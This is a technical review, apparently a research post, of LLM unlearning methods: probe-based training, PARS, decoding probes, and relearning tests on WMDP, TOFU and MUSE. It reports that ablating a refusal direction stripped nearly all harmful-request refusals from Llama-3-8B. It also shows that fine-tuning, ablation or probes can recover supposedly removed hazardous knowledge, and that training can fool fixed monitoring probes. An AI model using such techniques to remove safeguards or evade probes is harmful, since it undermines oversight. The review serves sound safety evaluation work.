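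Even this benefit depends on the layer. Yan and colleagues tried the probe at 12 layers. After 100 steps of relearning, the question score was between 37.8 and 39.9 at nine of them, only slightly below the 41.0 without a probe. It was between 31.9 and 33.5 at the other three, including the last layer, which they used for the main results on the books. With the probe at layer 28, which they used for WMDP, the score on the books was 38.0.

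They also measured how far 100 forget-set activations lay from the probe's boundary. The tenth percentile of this distance rose from 0.135 to 0.693 with PRISM, which they take as evidence that jailbreaks must move activations further to cross the boundary. But it rose to 0.612 with a version of NPO that uses weight smoothing and no probe, so most of the increase did not require training against a probe. They measured the distance with the same probe they used in training, so the result does not show whether a different probe would still recognise the forget-set texts.

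### Moving activations along a probe's direction

*Beyond Forgetting* uses linear probes, and its results are easier to interpret. Each probe detects truthfulness, positive sentiment, refusal, stereotypes, or an instruction such as answering in French, none of which is related to biological weapons. The paper tests whether moving hazardous texts' activations along a probe's direction changes the model's other behaviour as well as making it forget.

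Representational addition fine-tunes the model so that its forget-set activations move a distance c along the probe's direction r. Representational ablation subtracts c times the component along r. With h for the activation in the model being trained and h₀ for the original model's activation on the same text, the losses are:

addition: forget loss = average of ‖h − (h₀ + cr)‖²

ablation: forget loss = average of ‖h − (h₀ − c(r·h₀)r)‖²

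Both add RMU's retain loss, computed on Wikitext. The researchers changed only MLP weights in layer 7 and the two layers before it.

RMU pulls all hazardous activations towards one point, while addition shifts them all by the same vector. For example, if two texts have activations (2, 1) and (1, 3), with r = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 10, addition moves them to (8, 9) and (7, 11). Their difference is (1, −2) before and after, so even if training meets its target exactly, this layer still holds everything that distinguished the two texts.

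Ablation with c = 1 would delete the component along r, but the researchers set c to 50 for the truth direction on Zephyr-7B, which turns a reading of 2 into 2 − 50 × 2 = −98. Representational ablation in these experiments is therefore closer to strong steering than to deletion, with a strength proportional to each text's original reading.

The table gives the results for Zephyr-7B. The WMDP column averages the biology and cybersecurity questions. The WMDP-Bio scores come from a separate set of tests.

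| Method | WMDP | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.4 | 63.9 | 58.4 |
| Addition, random vector | 25.6 | 26.8 | 55.9 |
| Addition, truth vector | 28.2 | 29.7 | 54.9 |
| Ablation, random vector | 50.2 | 60.5 | 57.7 |
| Ablation, truth vector | 32.9 | 39.8 | 52.0 |

### Does the vector's meaning matter?

When a vector is added, its meaning seems to make almost no difference to forgetting. The random vector did slightly better than the truth vector, and vectors for positive sentiment, refusal and French brought the WMDP score to between 26.1% and 26.7%. A probe built by clustering distinguished true statements from false ones only 56.0% of the time, but adding its direction still lowered the score to 26.2%.

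A random vector could in principle happen to point along the truth direction, but this is very unlikely in so many dimensions. If u is a unit vector drawn evenly from all directions in d dimensions, then for any fixed unit vector r

probability that |u·r| ≤ ε is at least 1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε²/2)

With d = 4,096 and ε = 0.05, the exponent is −4,095 × 0.0025 / 2 ≈ −5.12, and exp(−5.12) ≈ 0.0060. The probability is therefore at least 1 − 0.012, or 98.8%. When u·r is between −0.05 and 0.05, the angle between the vectors is between 87 and 93 degrees. The true probability is higher, about 99.9%, because the magnitude of u·r is typically only 1/√4096, or about 0.016.

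The same bound applies to a bioweapons direction, if the model has one. So random addition almost certainly doesn't work by moving activations far along either direction. (The bound does not strictly cover RMU, which draws only positive entries for its vector.)

The more likely explanation is displacement, meaning that later layers fail because the activations have moved far from where they normally lie. One experiment tested this by drawing a new random vector at every training step. The activation that minimises the average squared distance to all the targets is the average of those targets:

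average of (h₀ + cu) = h₀ + c × average of u = h₀

The random vectors average to zero, so they don't push the activation in any consistent direction during training. The WMDP score stayed at 53.1%, and the cosine similarity between the original and new activations was 0.98, where 1 means they point the same way. With one fixed vector, the score fell to 26.5% and the similarity to 0.11.

Displacement may also explain why random ablation did so little. Ablation moves an activation by c times its reading, and its reading along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of its length. The researchers ran random ablation alongside several concepts, with a different strength for each. They list only one strength per concept, so the random runs presumably used it too. If so, the Zephyr-7B results line up as follows:

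| Strength c | 40 | 50 | 68 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | 52.1 | 50.2 | 47.9 | about 44 | 37.7 |
| MMLU | 57.6 | 57.7 | 58.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 |

The WMDP score falls steadily as the strength increases. Mistral-7B's score also falls, from 51.1% at a strength of 60 to 47.6% at 90 and 44.2% at 110. At a strength of 120, ablating a sentiment vector from Zephyr-7B gave 35.4%, close to the random vector's 37.7%. *Beyond Forgetting* argues that random ablation fails because it removes components unrelated to any concept. But truthfulness and sentiment aren't hazardous knowledge either. The truth vector may work better at a strength of 50 because biology texts have larger readings along it, which would make the displacement larger.

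Displacement does not explain all of the drop in WMDP score. At layer 30 of Zephyr-7B, adding the truth vector lowered the score to 32.0%, while adding a random vector at the same strength lowered it only to 47.9%. At layers 7 and 15, the two vectors had similar effects. Layer 30 is near the end of the model, so few layers remain for an unusual activation to disrupt. A random vector also barely favours one answer letter over another, so the correct letter can still score highest.

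### Side effects of the vector

The vector's meaning strongly affects the model's other behavior. Adding the truth vector raised Zephyr-7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 39.0% to 44.9%, while adding a random vector resulted in 38.4%. Adding a refusal vector to Llama-3-8B raised its refusal rate on harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%. Ablating that vector cut refusals of harmful instructions from 98.1% to 1.9%, so a model that unlearned biology this way would comply with almost every other harmful request.

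The Llama-3-8B model refused every harmless instruction, although the forget set contained no such instructions, so the retain loss on Wikitext had failed to confine the change to hazardous text. Its MMLU score fell only from 63.8% to 62.5%, because a multiple-choice test gives the model no opportunity to refuse.

The choice of texts still makes fine-tuning somewhat selective. The probe's direction alone does not separate hazardous knowledge from the rest. When the researchers added the same kind of vector to every prompt at run time, without fine-tuning, the WMDP and MMLU scores either both stayed about the same or both fell.

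### Satisfying the probe while keeping the knowledge

The main objection to training against a fixed probe is that the model can satisfy it and keep the hazardous knowledge. A linear probe computes one number from an activation. Suppose its weights have length 1 and it gives hazardous texts a 90% probability of being hazardous. To lower this to 10%, the model has to move their activations by about 4.4 along the probe's direction. If the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the other 4,095 can stay the same, and they may contain everything needed to answer questions that test the knowledge.

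PRISM's nonlinear probe is harder to satisfy but has the same weakness. Its first layer computes 64 numbers from the activation, so in a 4,096-dimensional model the activation can change along at least 4,032 dimensions without affecting the probe's output. Hardening the probe moves its decision boundary but doesn't make its output depend on more dimensions.

The researchers directly tested whether displaced knowledge survives unlearning by addition. In four Zephyr-7B models unlearned this way, with WMDP-Bio scores between 26.2% and 29.7%, they ablated the average direction in which unlearning had moved the activations. The scores rose to between 62.5% and 63.8%, almost the original 63.9%, without any further training.

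A fixed probe can also stop detecting harmful text because fine-tuning shifts all of the model's activations. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fine-tuned a version of Llama-3-8B against a frozen linear probe for harmful replies. Plots of the first five training steps show the activations of harmful and harmless replies moving in the same direction, until the average harmful one crosses the probe's boundary and the probe no longer flags harmful replies. The result differed when the researchers kept updating or retraining the probe.

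A fixed probe's score may decline partly for reasons unrelated to its use as a training target. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) rewarded a model for writing good code and tracked a probe that was not part of the reward. The fixed probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so refitting eliminated about half of the decline.

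### Toxic replies as a test case

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, tested the objection more fully by training new probes after fine-tuning. They asked Google's small Gemma-3-1B model to respond to toxic online comments, and a separate text classifier labeled each reply as toxic or non-toxic. They trained each linear probe on 500 examples, using layer 20 activations averaged over the reply.

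They trained the model in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to predict toxic comments, and a frozen probe added a penalty:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × p(toxic | h)

The aim was to let a model learn from unfiltered text without becoming more toxic. The gradient passes through the probe into the model, so training can lower the penalty directly by changing the model's activations.

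In preference training, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and the probe picked the least toxic as y⁺ and the most toxic as y⁻. Wehner and Fritz then used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the first reply relative to the second:

loss = −log σ(β log[P(y⁺)/P₀(y⁺)] − β log[P(y⁻)/P₀(y⁻)])

In DPO, the probe selects the training examples, but no gradient passes through it. NPO, which PRISM uses, keeps only the part of the DPO loss that concerns the unwanted text.

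The table shows the share of toxic replies to 100 new prompts and the AUC of three kinds of probe. AUC is the chance that a probe scores a random toxic reply higher than a random non-toxic one. Held-out probes were trained before the fine-tuning but not used in it, and retrained probes were trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

| Training | Toxic replies | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
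|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, 1 probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, 10 probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Preference, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference, 1 probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference, 10 probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

In supervised training, the probe's penalty hardly helped. The original model gave toxic replies to 22% of prompts, and training on toxic comments raised this to 38% without a probe and 35% with one. A difference of three replies in 100 could easily be due to chance. Making the penalty up to 1,000 times stronger did not reliably reduce toxicity either.

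The single probe used in training ended with an AUC of 0.942, compared with 0.974 for probes on the model trained without a penalty. Retrained probes, however, reached 0.973. Wehner and Fritz conclude that toxicity was still linearly readable, along slightly different directions. They suggest that training mostly lowered all the scores and kept their order, so a lower threshold would restore much of the old probe's accuracy. A uniform drop would not affect AUC, but it would make a probe with a fixed threshold miss many toxic replies.

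There are also many other directions that a new probe could find. Wehner and Fritz trained ten probes on different samples, and the probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25, or an angle of about 76 degrees. Lowering one probe's reading can leave most of the others usable.

Preference training with DPO worked better. With one probe, toxic replies fell from 23% to 14%, and the probe kept an AUC of 0.977. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO encourages the model to preserve the features that separate good replies from bad ones. A simpler explanation is that the model can't reduce the DPO loss just by moving activations away from the probe's boundary, so it has to change which replies it prefers. Neither explanation easily accounts for why DPO with the text classifier, which also sends no gradient through a probe, left toxicity much harder to detect.

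The comparison has other weaknesses. The two kinds of training used different data, and only the supervised kind trained the model on toxic text. Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. If we treat the replies before and after as independent, even the fall from 23 to 14 in 100 is less than two standard errors.

The high AUC after preference training is good for continued monitoring but bad for unlearning, because the model still holds the information. Wehner and Fritz say they can't tell whether preference training removed toxic reasoning or only stopped it from reaching the output. Similarly, a preference-trained model that avoids hazardous answers could still contain the information needed to produce them.

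## Training a model against probes that keep adapting

A fixed probe makes a poor training target because the model can satisfy it by shifting its activations along the few directions the probe uses. One remedy is to retrain the probe as the model changes. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, published in September 2026, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues used this idea to build an unlearning method called PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression). They also designed a more demanding probe and used it to check models trained with other unlearning methods.

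### Outputs that reveal nothing

The argument for looking inside the model starts with a theorem that a model's activations can still contain a fact even when its outputs reveal nothing about it.

In its last step, a language model multiplies the final activation by a matrix W, which has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score z, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits to probabilities:

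probability of token i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

Adding 5 to every logit multiplies every exponential by e⁵, or about 148, and this factor cancels. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, and so do logits of 7, 6 and 5.

A model's activations can contain information that this cancellation removes from its output. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the rows of W for three tokens are (1, 2), (0, 2) and (−1, 2). The activation (1, 0.5) gives logits of 2, 1 and 0, while (1, 3) gives 7, 6 and 5, so the output probabilities are the same. If the second coordinate is 3 when a statement is true and 0.5 when it is false, a linear probe on the activations can still separate true statements from false ones perfectly.

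The theorem also covers directions that only nearly cancel. Let v be a unit vector, and let ε be the most that a step of length 1 along v changes any logit, apart from a constant added to all of them. Let μ be the average position along v for a given version of the fact, and τ² the variance of random noise along v. Then

information in the activation ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²)

information in the output ≤ ε² × variance of μ

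N(μ) is the entropy power of μ, a measure of its spread that equals the variance if μ is normal. With a variance of 9, τ² = 1 and ε = 0.01, the activation holds at least 1.15 nats of information (about 1.7 bits), while the output holds at most 0.0009 nats. The first bound depends on the layers that compute the activation and the second on W, so training can lower one without changing the other.

The theorem proves that such a gap is possible, not that any particular unlearning method produces one. It also assumes noise that doesn't depend on the prompt, but a language model computes the same activation whenever it receives the same prompt. Its two bounds are not quite comparable, because one applies to the output's information for a fixed prompt and the other to the activation's information across all prompts. The two-dimensional example avoids the last two problems and is enough to show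 that the gap can exist.

In practice, much of the "hidden" information may still be in the output probabilities. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, tested a small Qwen model on whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It output "YES" every time and was right exactly half the time. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964, but the difference between the model's "YES" and "NO" logits gave 0.887. Changing the threshold on that difference raised accuracy to 81% without using the model's activations.

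### A probe that writes answers

The four-way probe that Li and colleagues used in 2024 can only output an answer letter. Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced it with a decoding probe, a linear map from the activation at one layer to a logit for every token in the vocabulary. They initialize the probe as a copy of the unlearned model's unembedding matrix W, train it on 80% of the forget-set questions to predict the tokens of the correct answers, and test it on the other 20%. To generate an answer, they use the probe to pick a token from the layer's activation, add that token to the text, run the model on the longer text, and repeat. The unlearned model's weights stay fixed throughout.

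The researchers removed the answer options from WMDP-Bio and kept each question with its correct answer. A language model then graded the probe's written answers from 1 to 4.

| | Four-way probe | Decoding probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Question and four options | Question only |
| Output | One letter | Written answer |
| Weights for Zephyr-7B | About 16,000 | About 131 million |
| Share of questions used for training | 50% | 80% |
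| Expected score without the knowledge | 25% | Unknown |

Reisizadeh and colleagues call their test "strictly stronger", and it does have advantages. A four-way probe fails if unlearning only stops the model from comparing the options, but a decoding probe doesn't need this comparison. It also trains on every token of an answer, so the same questions provide much more data.

But a probe with 131 million weights can learn a lot from its own training. About 1,000 correct answers on related subjects would teach it which terms are common and what a typical answer looks like. It could then make better guesses on the remaining questions and get higher grades, even if the model contained no knowledge about them. Testing on new questions only prevents the probe from repeating memorised answers.

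### Leakage after four unlearning methods

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr-7B unlearned with four methods:

- **GradDiff** raises the prediction loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set.
- **NPO** makes forget-set text less probable than it was in the original model.
- **SimNPO** does the same without referring to the original model, and adjusts for the length of the text.
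- **RMU** moves forget-set activations towards a random vector.

The models trained with GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO scored almost zero when they answered the WMDP-Bio questions themselves. (The lowest grade is 1, so the scores were presumably rescaled.) Decoding probes on their hidden layers still recovered substantial hazardous content. The paper shows the scores for each layer only in a graph, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

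Of the three methods with reported multiple-choice scores, RMU had the best (lowest) at 31.2%, compared with 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO. But it leaked substantially more than the other two in the decoding test. This is the most direct evidence against treating Li and colleagues' probe results as a sign that the knowledge was removed.

RMU's leakage also fits the earlier finding that unlearning by addition mostly shifts activations. Some differences remain after the shift, and a decoding probe has far more training data than a four-way probe for learning to read them.

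One question in MUSE-News, the BBC part of the MUSE benchmark, is what year the presenter Paul O'Grady hosted a certain party. Models unlearned with NPO, SimNPO and SAM (a version of NPO that smooths the weights, as PRISM does) answered 2004, 2000 and 2001, but probes at layer 28 of all three recovered the correct answer, 2005. After PARS, the probe at that layer produced an irrelevant phrase about Silicon Valley. This is one chosen example, but it is unlikely that all three probes produced the correct year by luck.

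### How PARS works

PARS uses decoding probes at four layers as opponents during unlearning:

1. Run forget-set text through the current model and record the activations at the four layers.
2. Refit the probe at each layer to predict the next token as well as it can.
3. Update the model to raise the probes' loss, while also lowering the NPO loss on the forget set and the prediction loss on the retain set.
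4. Repeat with the updated model.

With θ for the model's weights and φ for the probes' weights, the objective is

minimise over θ: forget loss + α × retain loss − (β/4) × L(θ, φ*)

where φ* is the φ that minimises L(θ, φ)

L is the sum of the four probes' losses, each of which is the average of −log p(next token). Because L has a minus sign in the model's objective, the objective improves when the probes do worse. Reisizadeh and colleagues set α to 6 and β to 0.5 on TOFU, and α to 4 and β to 0.75 on MUSE-News.

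Against a fixed probe, the model could raise the loss without limit by shifting its activations until the probe was confidently wrong. A probe that is refitted during training adjusts to the shift. If it includes a constant term, it can also ignore the activations and predict tokens from their overall frequencies, so its loss can't exceed the loss of that prediction. By the theorem behind LEACE, the loss reaches this maximum only when the average activation is the same before every possible next token.

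A model that reached the ceiling in its late layers could hardly predict the forget-set text. PARS therefore has to compromise, and α and β determine the balance. The probe loss also covers every token in the text, so it penalises the model for encoding grammar and ordinary words as well as the facts a developer wants to remove.

The extra probes increased memory use by an estimated 50% on TOFU and 15% on MUSE-News. They also added two hours of training on each benchmark, going from one hour to three on one and from two hours to four on the other. The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which is which.

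### PARS on news articles

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B on MUSE-News, before and after 75 steps of fine-tuning on a small part of the forget set. SURE is another unlearning method. The last column shows the score on knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

| Method | Word-for-word score | Question score | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56.3 | 63.7 | 55.2 |
| GradDiff | 22.5 → 73.2 | 53.4 → 57.1 | 42.0 |
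| NPO | 0.3 → 41.5 | 41.3 → 50.1 | 41.8 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 → 78.9 | 47.1 → 52.7 | 40.3 |
| SURE | 0.0 → 39.5 | 38.7 → 49.5 | 40.7 |
| SAM | 0.0 → 41.3 | 42.3 → 50.1 | 42.6 |
| PARS | 0.9 → 26.8 | 40.1 → 45.3 | 41.7 |

PARS had the lowest scores after relearning, and it reduced retained knowledge about as much as the other methods did. But Reisizadeh and colleagues overstate its lead when they say that, compared with SAM, it reduced the word-for-word score after relearning by 61% and the question score by 19%. The reductions calculated from their figures are 35% (from 41.3 to 26.8) and 10% (from 50.1 to 45.3). Comparing PARS with the other methods in the table doesn't give 61% or 19% either.

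A 35% reduction in word-for-word recall is still a good result. The question score is less impressive. With 100 questions, a 4.8-point difference could be due to chance. PARS had also left most of this knowledge in place, since the model scored 40.1 before any relearning. After relearning, it was back to 71% of the original score.

### PARS on invented authors

On TOFU, the main measure is an entailment score, the percentage of answers that a separate language model judges to entail the correct answer. PARS cut it from 26.7 to 13.0, while the other methods ended between 15.6 (SimNPO) and 22.4. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* calls this "perfect" forgetting in its introduction, but that would require a score of 0. With 400 questions, each score has a standard error of a little under two points, so PARS's lead over SimNPO could be due to chance.

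After relearning, PARS and NPO both scored 20.4. PARS had started lower, so relearning raised its score by 7.4 points and NPO's by 1.8. Training against adapting probes therefore gave PARS no final advantage over NPO, the simpler method it builds on.

The researchers also extracted much more from the models by sampling 64 answers to each question. On this test, PARS scored 73.7, which is 13% below the original model's 84.3, although the researchers claim a reduction of 82.7% in the introduction. RMU scored 96.7. These scores are far from the theorem's extreme case, in which the outputs reveal nothing.

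PARS's Min-K%++ score may also be a warning sign. Researchers use this score to guess whether a text was in a model's training data, based on how probable the model finds the text's least expected tokens. On the forget set, the original model scored −1.8, the other methods scored between −6.3 and −3.1, and PARS scored −104.6. Reisizadeh and colleagues treat lower scores as better, but a model that had never seen the texts would probably score near the others. Such an extreme score suggests that PARS made the texts abnormally improbable, which could help someone identify what the developer tried to remove.

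### No test on hazardous knowledge

Reisizadeh and colleagues used decoding probes to check other methods on WMDP-Bio, but they ran PARS only on news and invented authors. These subjects are easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge. Removing an invented author's birthplace doesn't require removing anything about real people, whereas in biology, a hazardous finding and a vaccine study may rely on the same facts about a virus.

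PARS might handle this overlap badly. If a developer used research papers as the forget set, the probes would learn to predict all the text in those papers, and the probe term would penalize the model for clearly encoding any of it. Only the retain set would preserve the model's knowledge of ordinary virology, and using Wikitext as the retain set did little to preserve it under RMU. It might help to apply the probe loss only to tokens that state a hazardous fact, but someone would have to label them.

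### Probes that fall behind the model

Training a model against an adapting classifier is older than PARS, and the classifier can miss information that remains in the model. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a text encoder to hide facts about a text's author from a classifier that kept learning alongside it. After 50 passes through the data, the classifier's accuracy was 49.0%, about the level of guessing. A new classifier of the same design, trained on the finished encoder with the same data, reached 56.0%.

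The first classifier had to follow activations that kept changing, while the new one was trained after they had stopped changing. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar result. The correlation between the opponent's predictions and the hidden attributes fell during training, but a separate logistic regression still recovered considerable information about them. A developer who uses PARS should therefore train new probes after unlearning ends, including at layers that PARS did not target.

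Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, tested a simpler method with linear probes. The probes detect whether a language model has memorised a passage. For each memorised passage, they wrote a control passage in a similar style that the model had not memorised. The method penalises the difference between the two along the probe's direction r:

penalty = average of (r·[h(memorised) − h(control)])²

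On Pythia-70M, a very small model, the method refit the direction r every 25 steps. It made each memorised token about 26 times less probable on average, while the model kept 88.6% of its general capability. Training the model to say it didn't know made the tokens only about three times less probable, and the model kept 79.4% of its general capability. Penalising the whole difference between the activations, instead of its component along r, suppressed the tokens much less for the same loss of capability.

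If the penalty reaches zero, the two kinds of passage match along r, but a new probe can still use another direction. Rupa and Andy also found that a new probe's accuracy can be misleading. After they trained the model, probes fitted on some passages and tested on others sometimes got nearly every label wrong. An accuracy of 5% on two equally common labels can be mistaken for successful erasure, even though reversing each prediction gives 95%.

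They therefore reported either the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy, whichever was higher. This raises the score expected by chance, so they recalculated that chance score with shuffled labels. When they took the best score from five layers, shuffled labels scored above 92.9% one time in 20. A probe score of 90% on this test would therefore be weak evidence that any of the knowledge remained.

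### Probes can succeed on models that never learned

A probe can score highly after unlearning even when the knowledge has not survived. Gao, Unal and colleagues show why in *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (April 2026). They tested image classifiers that had unlearned one class of picture, such as aeroplanes, and new models trained from scratch without that class. They fitted linear probes to all the models, using labelled pictures of every class.

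The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The random-label method trains the model to give wrong answers for the forgotten class.

| Model | CIFAR-10, output | CIFAR-10, probe | CIFAR-100, output | CIFAR-100, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 94.0% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Never trained on the class | 0% | 77.4% | 0% | 85.2% |
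| Random-label unlearning | 0% | 92.5% | 0% | 79.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 74.8% | 0.2% | 72.4% |

The models trained without the class could not label it, but probes recognised it most of the time. On CIFAR-100, the probe did even better on these models than on the original model. Gao and colleagues attribute this to features that transfer between classes. The probe then learns from its labelled pictures which of these features mark the missing class.

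So the never-trained model, rather than random guessing, is the right baseline. *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) expresses this as a forgetting gap:

gap = probe accuracy on the unlearned model − probe accuracy on the retrained model

On CIFAR-10, the gap is 15.1 points for random-label unlearning, which is good evidence that information about the class survived. For SCRUB, the gap is −2.6 points, though its probe accuracy of 74.8% would look like a clear failure without the control. On CIFAR-100, even random-label unlearning has a negative gap.

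Comparing against one retrained model may not be enough, because chance in training makes retrained models differ. *Erased, but Not Gone* therefore compared the unlearned models' activations with those of ten retrained models. It treated activations within the retrained models' normal range as a lack of evidence for residual information rather than proof of forgetting.

### Never-trained controls for language models

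TOFU allows a similar control for language models, because researchers themselves add its invented authors to a model. They can train one copy on all the authors and another without the forget set. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this with Llama-3.1-8B. Given a question and the correct answer so far, the copy trained without the forget set still predicted 61% of the answer's tokens. Many of these are probably common words or names from the question. But *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that such a model also answers a considerable share of the questions correctly, including some whose answers seem hard to infer.

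Reisizadeh and colleagues compare each unlearned model's hidden layers with its output and with the original model, but not with a model that never saw the forget set. Without this control, TOFU answers recovered by a decoding probe could be lucky guesses. The missing control weakens their conclusion about how much knowledge remains on all three benchmarks.

A partial substitute is to ask a model about facts it could not have learned. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. In the 7B model, linear probes scored 80 to 83 on questions about facts in the training data, and 61 to 64 on questions about events after the training data ended. The two sets of questions came from different sources, so knowledge may not explain the whole difference. An untrained network is another possible control. When Rupa and Andy gave Pythia-70M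 random weights, their measure of memorisation still averaged 0.188, compared with 0.323 for the trained model.

Another approach doesn't require training a probe. Kim and colleagues took the activation at one layer of the model that had learned the authors and inserted it at the same layer of the model that hadn't. The second model then predicted the target token every time, so the activation contained the answer, and layers that had never learned the fact could still use it.

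Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, turned this kind of swap into a measure of how much has gone. They insert activations into the original model and record how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. They do this with activations from the unlearned model and from a never-trained one, and divide:

erased share at a layer = fall with unlearned activations / fall with never-trained activations

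In one example, the falls at layer 13 were 0.299 and 1.299, so unlearning had erased 23% (0.299/1.299) of the information there. The final score averages this ratio over the layers and questions, with more weight on layers that hold more of the knowledge. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and 1 means the unlearned model is no better a source of it than the never-trained one.

On TOFU, SimNPO scored 0.739, RMU 0.667, NPO 0.619 and GradDiff 0.515. All four were below 0.77, the threshold that best separated models trained with the forget set from those trained without it. These scores came from settings chosen without using this measure. Using it to choose the settings raised NPO's score by 0.199, so some of the remaining knowledge is due to how developers tune a method rather than to the method's limits.

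Lee and colleagues also show why an old readout can make knowledge look erased when it isn't. In the example above, reading each layer directly with the model's fixed output matrix gave a score of 0.801, while inserting the activations into the original model gave 0.209. Unlearning had apparently changed how the activations represented the answer, but the original model's later layers could still decode it.

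The missing control for WMDP-Bio is harder to build because it requires training a language model from scratch without the hazardous papers. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) are close to such a control. No published study seems to have trained a decoding probe on one of them, so it is unclear how much of the content recovered after RMU came from hazardous knowledge in Zephyr-7B and how much came from general biology and the probe's own training.

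## What comes back when an unlearned model is fine-tuned

Fine-tuning an unlearned model can teach it answers from the new training data, and a decoding probe trained on the model can learn answers in the same way. Choosing the test questions carefully avoids this problem.

Fine-tuning is a stricter test of removal than asking questions because it changes the weights. Questions only test whether the model can retrieve a fact with its current weights. If RMU has made a few layers scramble every question about viruses, fine-tuning can repair those layers, but it can't restore a fact that isn't stored anywhere in the weights unless the training text contains it.

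That exception weakens the simplest relearning tests, in which researchers fine-tune the model on part of the forget set and count the steps until its score returns. The model may be learning the answers again from that text, and no particular number of steps shows whether it recovered old knowledge or learned it anew.

### Testing on facts left out of the fine-tuning

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids reteaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer (1948), the weights would look the same had the answer been 1949, apart from randomness in training. With θ for the original weights, U(θ) for the unlearned ones and Y for the answer, this means

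I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, or how much one quantity reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it:

1. Collect facts that the model knows and that give no clue to one another, such as the years of unrelated events.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

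One way to test an unlearned model is to fine-tune it on some of the facts it was supposed to forget, such as the years of certain events, and then test it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the score on the held-out facts rises, those facts must still have been in the weights. Fine-tuning on the first group only undoes whatever was stopping the model from expressing both groups.

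Each of the four datasets had 785 questions, with 157 held out at a time. One covered the years of twentieth-century events, and another came from MMLU. The third was a filtered version of WMDP, because some questions in the full version rely on the same piece of information and others test skills. The fourth paired invented people with random birth years, which the researchers first had to teach the model.

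They mainly used Llama-3-8B and compared three unlearning methods: RMU, GradDiff, and training on wrong answers. To summarise the results, they calculated

recovery rate = held-out score of the unlearned model after fine-tuning / held-out score of the original model after the same fine-tuning

For the three datasets of facts the model learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model scores 64%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 56%, but a model that knew nothing would score 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 39%. Counting only points above guessing, the unlearned model in this example has recovered about 80%.

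On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that the model's score on knowledge it was supposed to keep fell to 25%, but fine-tuning still brought back most of the forgotten years. The need to protect other knowledge therefore doesn't explain why RMU failed to remove them.

They also recovered most of the accuracy lost by the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, although linear probes had done little better than guessing on RMU models.

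### Two checks on the test

A test like this could miss knowledge that is still in the model. To check, Deeb and Roger built a model that certainly still held the facts after unlearning. They taught it the random birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the layers that stored the facts did not change. Accuracy on the unlearned birth years fell from 98% to 35%, and fine-tuning on some of those brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

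The other risk is that fine-tuning on some facts helps the model guess the rest. A model that had never seen the birth years scored at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after fine-tuning on the others, so learning some of the years helped it little in guessing the rest.

The birth years were also the only dataset in the main experiment where unlearning seemed to work. The recovery rate was below 35% for GradDiff and for training on wrong answers, but it stayed high for RMU. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so little can have survived the first two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts added by fine-tuning, like these, are stored fairly superficially and are easier to remove. This is a reason to give less weight to results on TOFU, including the relearning results for PARS, because TOFU's invented authors are also added to a model by fine-tuning.

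A low score on the held-out facts is weaker evidence than a high one. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, fine-tuning on some facts would not bring back the others. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't measure skills, such as combining facts into a plan.

### Methods that do better

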